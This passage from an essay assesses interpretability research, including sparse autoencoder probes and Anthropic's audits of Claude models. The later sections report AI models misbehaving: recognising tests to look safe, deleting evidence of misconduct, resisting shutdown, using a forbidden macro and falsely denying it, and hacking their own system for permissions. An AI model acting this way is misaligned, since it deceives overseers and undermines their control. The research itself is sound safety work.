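| They find it fascinating | People stay even when they expect less from it |
| Mentors and courses lead them to it | Newcomers choose what their teachers know, and follow when a leading researcher changes direction |

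Nanda's reasons for thinking the field too popular support several of these. He told Wiblin that interpretability is "a bit of a nerd snipe", a problem that technically minded people find hard to put down, and that it has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. The field also needs unusually little computing power, because researchers rarely have to train a language model. It requires little mathematics beyond linear algebra, probability and a few other basics. Nanda's team benefits from a good supply of recruits, so he has little reason to exaggerate the field's popularity.

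The evidence fits the career explanation less well. Segerie wrote that the interpretability places at MATS were among the most competitive, and that many people tried hard, failed to get in and lost motivation. A newcomer who cared only about getting a safety job might have done better to apply for something less crowded. But there were jobs in interpretability. Of the 15 organisations founded in 2024 in the growth analysis, six work on interpretability, and they have 57 of the 83 staff. More than half of those 57 are at one company, Goodfire. Interpretability skills are also useful outside safety, so a graduate might still think the risk worth taking.

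Segerie's history suggests that people may enter and leave interpretability for different reasons. He wondered how he could reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. He stopped considering it a priority after he examined how it was supposed to reduce risk. If he is typical, people enter the field because it is easy for them to do so, then decide whether to stay partly based on their beliefs about safety. Most established researchers would then say in a survey that they believe the field is important, even if few had chosen it for that reason.

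Researchers don't seem to have quickly abandoned sparse autoencoders after disappointing results. DeepMind's interpretability team gave them a lower priority in 2025, yet Arb Research estimates that 50 to 100 people worked on them and related tools that year. It lists 44 pieces of work, more than for any other area of interpretability. This counts a little against the idea that beliefs about usefulness determine what people work on. But several of the 44 are critical studies of the tools, and researchers may have started others before the disappointing results came out. Nanda said that some people were still interpreting small algorithmic tasks, which had been popular three years earlier and which he no longer considered very productive, though habit or old course material could explain why they continued.

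Nanda has stayed in interpretability despite losing hope in its most ambitious version. He says he finds the problems pretty and is motivated by quick feedback, which fits the explanation that researchers choose the field out of fascination. He also says his estimate of interpretability's expected value has not fallen much, because he has become more optimistic about its modest uses. Someone who cared only about safety could therefore have made the same choice.

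Employers may have less influence over what researchers study than their budgets suggest. Arb Research quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets anyone to work on anything, because researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". He was probably exaggerating, but if he is even partly right, researchers' tastes matter more than their employers' preferences.

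A few mentors could account for a large share of the field. Nanda takes on about eight people at MATS every six months, or about 48 in three years, and he put the whole field at a couple of hundred people. If all 48 stayed, he would have trained about a quarter of a field of 200. Some will have left, and others would have joined without him. Google DeepMind's impression that its turn to pragmatic interpretability influenced researchers elsewhere also fits this explanation, though teams can misjudge their own influence.

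Ease of entry and teaching seem to be the best-supported explanations for why newcomers choose interpretability, but they are hard to separate because a good course is both a way for a teacher to influence students and a way to make the subject easier to enter. The evidence for career motives is weaker, and none of the evidence rules out a sincere belief in the field's importance. Critics are probably right that many people enter interpretability for reasons other than a careful comparison of what would help most, but the same may be true of other fields.

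### Whether interpretability's share has fallen

If researchers choose interpretability because it is easy to enter, its share of researchers should fall when other areas get clear methods of their own. Several areas now have them. In evaluation, the growth analysis dates METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute to 2023, and by 2025 Arb Research considered the subject large enough for its own top-level section. Research on emergent misalignment also grew quickly. Arb Research describes it as a new agenda that soon led to "a stream of exciting work", and estimates that 10 to 50 people worked on it in 2025. Researchers can study it just by fine-tuning a model and questioning it.

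These examples suggest that researchers move quickly into any area where they can run informative experiments, whether or not it involves looking inside a model. They don't show that interpretability shrank. The 2023 figure (14 of 16 projects, or 88%) covers students on one course, while the 2025 figure (a fifth of researchers) covers staff at dozens of organisations, so the difference may have nothing to do with time.

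The founding dates are slightly better evidence, and they show no decline up to 2024, when interpretability organisations made up a large share of the new ones. None of the five organisations founded in 2025 is labelled as an interpretability organisation, but five is a very small number. These figures also miss changes inside older organisations, because the analysis records only their present size. For example, the table would not change if Google DeepMind's team moved all its people from sparse autoencoders to testing models.

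Interpretability's share of AI safety as a whole has probably fallen, because governance and other non-technical work grew faster. In 2022, the growth analysis's author estimated that the field had 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The same author's 2025 estimates were 600 and 500. If interpretability made up a fifth of technical work in both years, its share of the whole fell from 15% to 11%. Some of the apparent growth comes from more thorough counting. The rest seems unlikely to have come from governance becoming easier, since governments created many of the jobs, including 50 at the European AI Office, founded in 2024.

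The prediction about ease is therefore still largely untested. Interpretability may have become easier along with competing areas, in which case we shouldn't expect its share to fall much. Nanda found his latest group of MATS researchers notably more productive than earlier ones and guessed that language models were the reason, because they help newcomers more than experts. They could also help newcomers in other areas.

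Following one programme for several years would test the explanation more directly. Suppose ARENA added two weeks of good teaching on evaluating models, and most final projects moved from interpretability to evaluation the next year. If nothing else had changed, this would suggest that students were choosing what they had learned to do. If they kept choosing interpretability, it would be more plausible that they found it more interesting or important.

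### What sixty newcomers' choices are worth

The reasons for interpretability's popularity matter most to people who treat popularity as evidence. Suppose a foundation is choosing between interpretability and a rival approach, and has no initial view about which matters more for safety. It then learns that 60 of 100 newcomers chose interpretability and 40 chose the rival.

If each newcomer judged the question independently and had a 60% chance of getting it right, their choices would be very strong evidence. The 40 choices for the rival cancel out 40 of the 60 for interpretability and leave 20. Each of those 20 multiplies the odds that interpretability matters more by 1.5, which is 60% divided by 40%. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5^20, or about 3,300, so the foundation could be almost certain that interpretability matters more.

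Suppose that the 60 all followed one mentor and the 40 all followed another, equally reliable mentor. The foundation then has only two opinions, which cancel out, so it should still consider the approaches equally likely to matter more. The same is true if everyone chose the subject with better courses. If instead ten people had judged for themselves and split six to four, while the other 90 took the easier option, the foundation should think there is about a 69% chance that interpretability matters more. That is useful information, but much less than the headcount seemed to provide.

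The foundation should react differently if it has direct evidence that the work is useful. Suppose that some of the 60 built a tool for detecting lies, and outsiders tested it on 100 models that they had secretly trained to lie and 100 honest ones. The tool flagged 90 of the lying models and wrongly flagged two of the honest ones. The foundation then learns that the tool's inventors went into interpretability because the projects were short and the jobs paid well. This is no reason to trust the result less, because the tool would have flagged the same 90 lying models whatever its inventors' motives.

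The inventors' motives would matter more if they had chosen the test themselves, because people who want visible success have a reason to pick models whose lies are easy to catch. In that case, the foundation could have someone else choose the models, and it would learn far more from that than from asking the inventors about their careers.

The same reasoning applies to less popular subjects. If ease determines which subjects people choose, the growth analysis's count of only eight people in agent foundations is very weak evidence about the subject's importance. It also doesn't show that the subject is valuable but neglected. People may avoid it because it is hard to start, because they have tried it and found nothing, or because they think it doesn't matter.

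Whatever its causes, a field's popularity should still affect the next researcher's choice, because it makes the field less neglected. Nanda advises people who are indifferent between subjects to choose a more neglected one. But he thinks people in AI safety get too caught up in neglectedness and overestimate how easily researchers can switch subjects. He believes he would be much less effective elsewhere, even apart from what he has learned about interpretability, because the field is so well suited to the way he thinks. Fascination is a good reason for someone like him to choose the field, since it makes the work better, but it gives a foundation little reason to conclude that the field matters more than others.

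## Evidence on whether interpretability's progress has served safety

Researchers have compared interpretability tools with simpler ones on safety-relevant tasks, and AI companies have used interpretability tools to examine models before releasing them. A company's audit supports the case that interpretability has helped safety if evidence from inside the model changed anyone's conclusions about the model or what the company did with it. Internal evidence that agrees with ordinary tests also has some value, but only if it could have disagreed.

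### Better autoencoders, no better probes

A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity into components and rebuilds the activity from them. Researchers usually grade it on how closely the copy matches the original and how few components are active at once, since a few are easier to interpret than hundreds. Improving one score usually makes the other worse, because using more components tends to make the copy closer. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design with a better trade-off. By the end of that year, researchers had published at least eight designs.

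Neither score shows whether the components match the concepts the model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. Several of the people behind the 2024 design, at Google DeepMind, checked this on a practical task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the mostly negative results in 2025.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. The ordinary kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in that activity. The other kind could use only a few of the autoencoder's components. They expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because relying on a few clean concepts such as danger or violence would leave it less room to learn accidental cues.

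The task was deliberately hard. Some harmful requests were disguised with jailbreaks, and others were wrapped in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the probes' training data. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

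The linear probe scored about 0.999. A probe using one component couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 components fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders seem to have discarded useful information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt copy of the activity scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original on familiar test prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. So a copy can be good enough for familiar prompts and still leave out what a monitor needs to recognise a new attack.

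In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder probes on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They simulated an engineer who tries several methods on each task and keeps the one that does best on validation examples, then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to five standard methods improved the final results. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than with the standard methods alone.

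The researchers then looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer up to 19 times as common as the other, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested probes on text unlike the training text. On average, autoencoder probes didn't help in any of these conditions. One component detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, and its label, "mentions of living rooms", seemed right. But when the researchers translated the prompts into French, it scored 0.64, where guessing would score 0.5.

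The study also tested whether the field's progress on its own scores had made autoencoders better probes. Newer designs did slightly better than older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction may not be a great guide to the tasks researchers care about. This is a clear example of the streetlight effect, because researchers had spent more than a year improving scores that were easy to measure, with little gain on tasks like these.

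The two studies aren't fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. But both had put a lot of work into autoencoders, and Rajamanoharan was first author of the paper on the 2024 design, so they had more reason to hope autoencoders would succeed than fail.

Anthropic had earlier found autoencoder probes slightly ahead of ordinary probes on a biology task. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that such a lead could arise when autoencoder probes use activity from the whole text but ordinary probes use only the end of it. Under those conditions, the autoencoder probes won on 19.6% of tasks instead of 2.2%. When the ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

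Critics can't count all this as evidence against looking inside models, because the method that performed best, a probe, also uses a model's internals. But researchers were already training such probes in 2016, and a probe explains very little about how a model works. Years of work on a more elaborate tool had therefore added almost nothing here to what a simple one could do.

DeepMind's team gave autoencoders a lower priority because other groups had reported similarly poor results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, and because the few clear successes came mostly from niche or contrived tasks. Smith and colleagues guessed that the field had invested too much in autoencoders.

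Autoencoders were better at revealing things researchers hadn't thought to look for. A linear probe can't easily do this, because someone must first decide what it should detect and collect examples. According to Google DeepMind, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucination when they found, by chance, components that responded to whether the model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these components could make the model invent answers instead of responding that it didn't know, or respond that it didn't know to simple questions.

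Autoencoders also helped researchers find faults in data. Smith's team noticed a component for question marks and realised that only the harmless prompts in the team's training data included questions. The team corrected this before comparing the probes, which presumably helped the linear probe score highly. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They could also find this fault with a simple classifier, so part of the autoencoder's advantage may be convenience.

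### Zero misbehaviour in a hundred tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested the model in 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the company's published account of its tests, reports that the model did not misbehave in any of them. But in over 80% of the scenarios, its output included a remark that it seemed to be in a test.

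Anthropic's interpretability researchers investigated how much of the perfect score this recognition explained. They first used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Components for fake or suspicious content and for machine-written text were among those that had become much more active on these scenarios. Training had apparently made the model more alert to artificial situations.

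They then collected 14 directions in the model's activity that might carry this recognition, ten from the autoencoder and four from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. The difference between the model's activity on the two prompts gives a steering vector for being tested. Subtracting that vector should push the model towards treating its situation as real.

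Subtracting any one of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests much less often. For most of the vectors, the model then misbehaved in 5% of the scenarios or fewer, and for some it never did. The highest rate was 8% or 9%. In one scenario, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. Normally it refused emphatically. With one of the vectors subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

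The researchers repeated the experiment on two other tests:

| Test | Model said it was in a test | Misbehaviour, normal model | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

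In the tempting scenarios, the newer model's recognition of tests could explain most of its apparent improvement over Sonnet 4, since suppressing that recognition brought its rate close to the older model's. In the sabotage test, recognition could explain only a small part of the improvement, because the rate with recognition suppressed was still only a few percent, far below 40%. Anthropic concluded that the improvement was partly real.

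All these figures are rough. A model that misbehaves in 3% of such situations still has about a 5% chance of behaving well in all 100 scenarios. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective of 14 directions, and nobody knows how completely that direction suppressed the recognition.

A more serious problem is that the vector might cause the misbehaviour it seems to uncover. If a direction combines recognition of tests with a concern for doing the right thing, subtracting it would remove both, and a model that would have behaved well in real use would start to misbehave. The autoencoder's component for fake or suspicious content could plausibly be such a direction, because it also makes the model more likely to write the word "fraud". Subtracting it might make the model miss the test, the fraud or both.

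Anthropic had some evidence against this possibility. Subtracting ten random autoencoder directions of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so not just any disturbance causes it. The paired prompts also contain nothing about good or bad conduct. But Anthropic couldn't rule the possibility out, and it acknowledged that the intervention might have weakened the model's reasoning.

A better check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a related project in which researchers trained models to act differently in evaluations. If suppressing such a model's recognition that it is being tested makes it behave as it was trained to in real use, the vector is probably revealing that behaviour rather than creating it.

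Both sides of the streetlight dispute can cite the Sonnet audit. Defenders can point out that Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score on a behavioural test, and that intervening on the model's internals gave the best indication of how far to trust that score. Google DeepMind's interpretability team couldn't think of a method it expected to work better, partly because models can recognise test material that another model wrote. Critics can reply that Sonnet 4.5 had written in plain English that it suspected a test, so nobody needed interpretability to see that the score was doubtful.

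Critics can add that a simple tool worked best. According to DeepMind's team, the most effective direction came from a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it despite the field's investment in them. This comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's value, since it had shown the researchers what changed during training. In a separate set of longer conversations, its component for fake or suspicious content was also one of the few directions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour at once.

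The internal evidence led Anthropic to conclude that it might be underrating Sonnet 4.5's risk because the model could recognize tests, and that it needed more realistic tests. Overall, Anthropic still considered the model very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released, and it justified the release's safeguards by citing automated tests of the model's capabilities.

### A planted goal and an imaginary Oxford paper

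Nobody knows for certain what a commercial model would do outside tests, so researchers sometimes plant a flaw in a model and see whether others can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the model exploited the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so.

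To plant the objective, the researchers invented an academic paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers put documents about the paper into the training data, then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases without admitting it. Noticing a symptom, such as chocolate in odd recipes, was easier than discovering that the model had learned about errors in the scoring and was exploiting them.

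Google DeepMind admired the study but thought the data made the hidden goal easier to find. A small fraction of the documents given to the auditors were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. The DeepMind team considered it highly unclear that these solutions would work on a real hidden goal, and a goal that arose by accident might leave no suspicious documents to find.

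Later experiments supported the objection. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes earlier work in which AI agents acted as the auditors. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents, but failed with one that wasn't. The autoencoder may have worked largely as an index to the training data.

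Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game with a natural language autoencoder, a new tool that describes a model's activity in words. It consists of two language models. One turns the activity at a given point in a text into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the activity closely, so the description has to carry information about it, but the reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable.

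The researchers kept the planted documents out of the tool's training data, and some of the AI agents had no access to the target model's training data. Those agents still found the root cause in some runs, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions that called this a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help under any conditions.

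This is the best answer so far to the complaint about searching, but the tool had advantages. The researchers built it from a copy of the model being investigated, so the planted documents were already somewhere in its weights. This is fair, because they would do the same in a real audit, but a goal that no document had described might be harder for the tool to put into words. The researchers also changed the grading rules after deciding that the old ones gave too little credit for internal evidence.

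The results also depended on where the researchers looked. When the tool read activity from later in the network, its output referred to individual biases but never to reward models. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the documents, did so well by searching that the tool added nothing.

No release depended on the model in the auditing game, which researchers had deliberately built to behave badly. But *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* reports that methods from the game informed Anthropic's later audits of the models it sells.

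### When a clearer prompt was enough

Palisade Research first reported that AI models resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes this resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro to a misguided attempt to complete what the model saw as its main goal, rather than to a wish to survive. The team reached this revised conclusion only by reading the model's reasoning and clarifying the prompt, without any evidence from its internals.

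Other models were harder to explain. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The strength and clarity of the instruction to allow shutdown affected whether models obeyed it. Oddly, they were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that developers write) than in the user's message.

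One prompt told models that allowing the shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Stricter prompts like this mostly reduced resistance, but Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%, so ambiguous instructions can't be the whole explanation. One of the researchers behind the trials agreed with Nanda that the behaviour came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task rather than an overall survival motive, but still wanted a much better understanding of what motivates models and how training shapes it.

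Internal methods might help with Grok 4, though nobody has shown that they would. DeepMind's team didn't start with them on Gemini because applying them to such a large model was expensive, so critics can't cite the case as a failure of those methods. The simple approach also needed reasoning that people could read, and the UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that readable reasoning is becoming less dependable.

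### Thoughts that Claude didn't write down

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in 2026 when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

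The cause was in the data, as in Casper's parable about the mislabelled photographs, but here the researchers learned what to look for from evidence inside the model. They might have found the fault without that evidence, since answering in the wrong language is a fairly strong hint of a problem in a model's training.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deceit. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer itself and relied on that. Deception came up in them only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers took this as a sign that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which traces the influence of sparse autoencoder features on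 an answer, also indicated that the model had relied on its own calculation.

A similar inspection of Mythos Preview found worse behavior. Told to complete a task without using macros (small automated routines), the model used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. According to the descriptions, it was reasoning about how to mislead whoever graded the work, but none of that reasoning appeared in what it wrote.

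The researchers also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognized a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random points in each response, generated a description for each point, and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

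The measure is crude. Each response gets 50 descriptions, so if one description in a thousand wrongly refers to a test, about 5% of responses will contain such a mistake. On a test involving blackmail, the tool found less awareness of being tested than the model's own text revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely on the direction of change and don't treat the percentages as the model's actual level of suspicion. The measure fell when they steered the model away from thinking it was in a test. When they rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same on all of them.

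The tool's descriptions also contain fabricated details. For example, its description of a passage about a Korean dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers put more trust in broad themes that recur across several descriptions, and they found that such claims about a text are more often true. But they could check only claims about the text. The claims that matter most in an audit are about what the model was thinking, and nobody can check those in the same way.

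Evidence from model internals changed several conclusions in these audits, and in the language case it led auditors to a specific fault that developers could correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the findings as diagnoses and don't credit any of them with delaying or permitting a release.

### Help around the edges

In September 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten surveyed the field's main tools, drawing heavily on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had used a linear probe to estimate that the model recognised tests 8% to 17% of the time. Suppressing this recognition made the model modestly more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Anthropic also made its tests less obvious, which the blog describes as the definitive solution.

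Another result from the same audit makes the worry about the Sonnet vectors more concrete. Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as hacking the computer it was running on to give itself more permissions. Researchers found that sparse autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code were active at these moments, but suppressing them made the model more aggressive. The features had apparently been helping the model detect risks and avoid such actions. Someone who trusted the labels alone would have made the model more dangerous, though the experiment that revealed this mistake also relied on the model's internals.

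Anthropic researchers later repeated a version of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment with another tool, which finds the directions that make a model more likely to say a given word. When they suppressed every direction they found for fakeness, the model's rate of blackmail in one scenario rose from 0% to 7%. Getting a similar result with a second tool makes the original finding more credible, but suppressing a whole family of concepts could also have side effects, so the cause remains in doubt.

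Google's use of methods that examine a model's internals has been more routine. The misuse probes in its products run while people use a model, so they affect safety more directly than most audit findings. Smith's team had predicted this kind of use for linear probes when it reported their near-perfect scores. For the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, DeepMind's interpretability team looked for strange behaviour mainly by reading transcripts from the model's training. The team found some awareness of tests and signs of something like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading".

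None of these uses required understanding a whole model. The ambitious programme can be tested on much smaller models. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, presented uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Gemma 2 9B has about six million times as many. No release depends on models this small, and success on them would not show that a method works on large ones. But a method that failed on them would be hard to defend as a way of understanding Claude or GPT.

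Astral Codex Ten concludes that current tools can help in minor ways but that nobody should rely on them as a solution. The debate over OpenAI's GPT-6 suggests that many specialists agree. Shortly before the survey appeared, critics complained that parts of GPT-6's design seemed to weaken its readable reasoning, and some people suggested using interpretability to monitor the model instead. Experts in alignment and interpretability replied that interpretability wasn't good enough yet.
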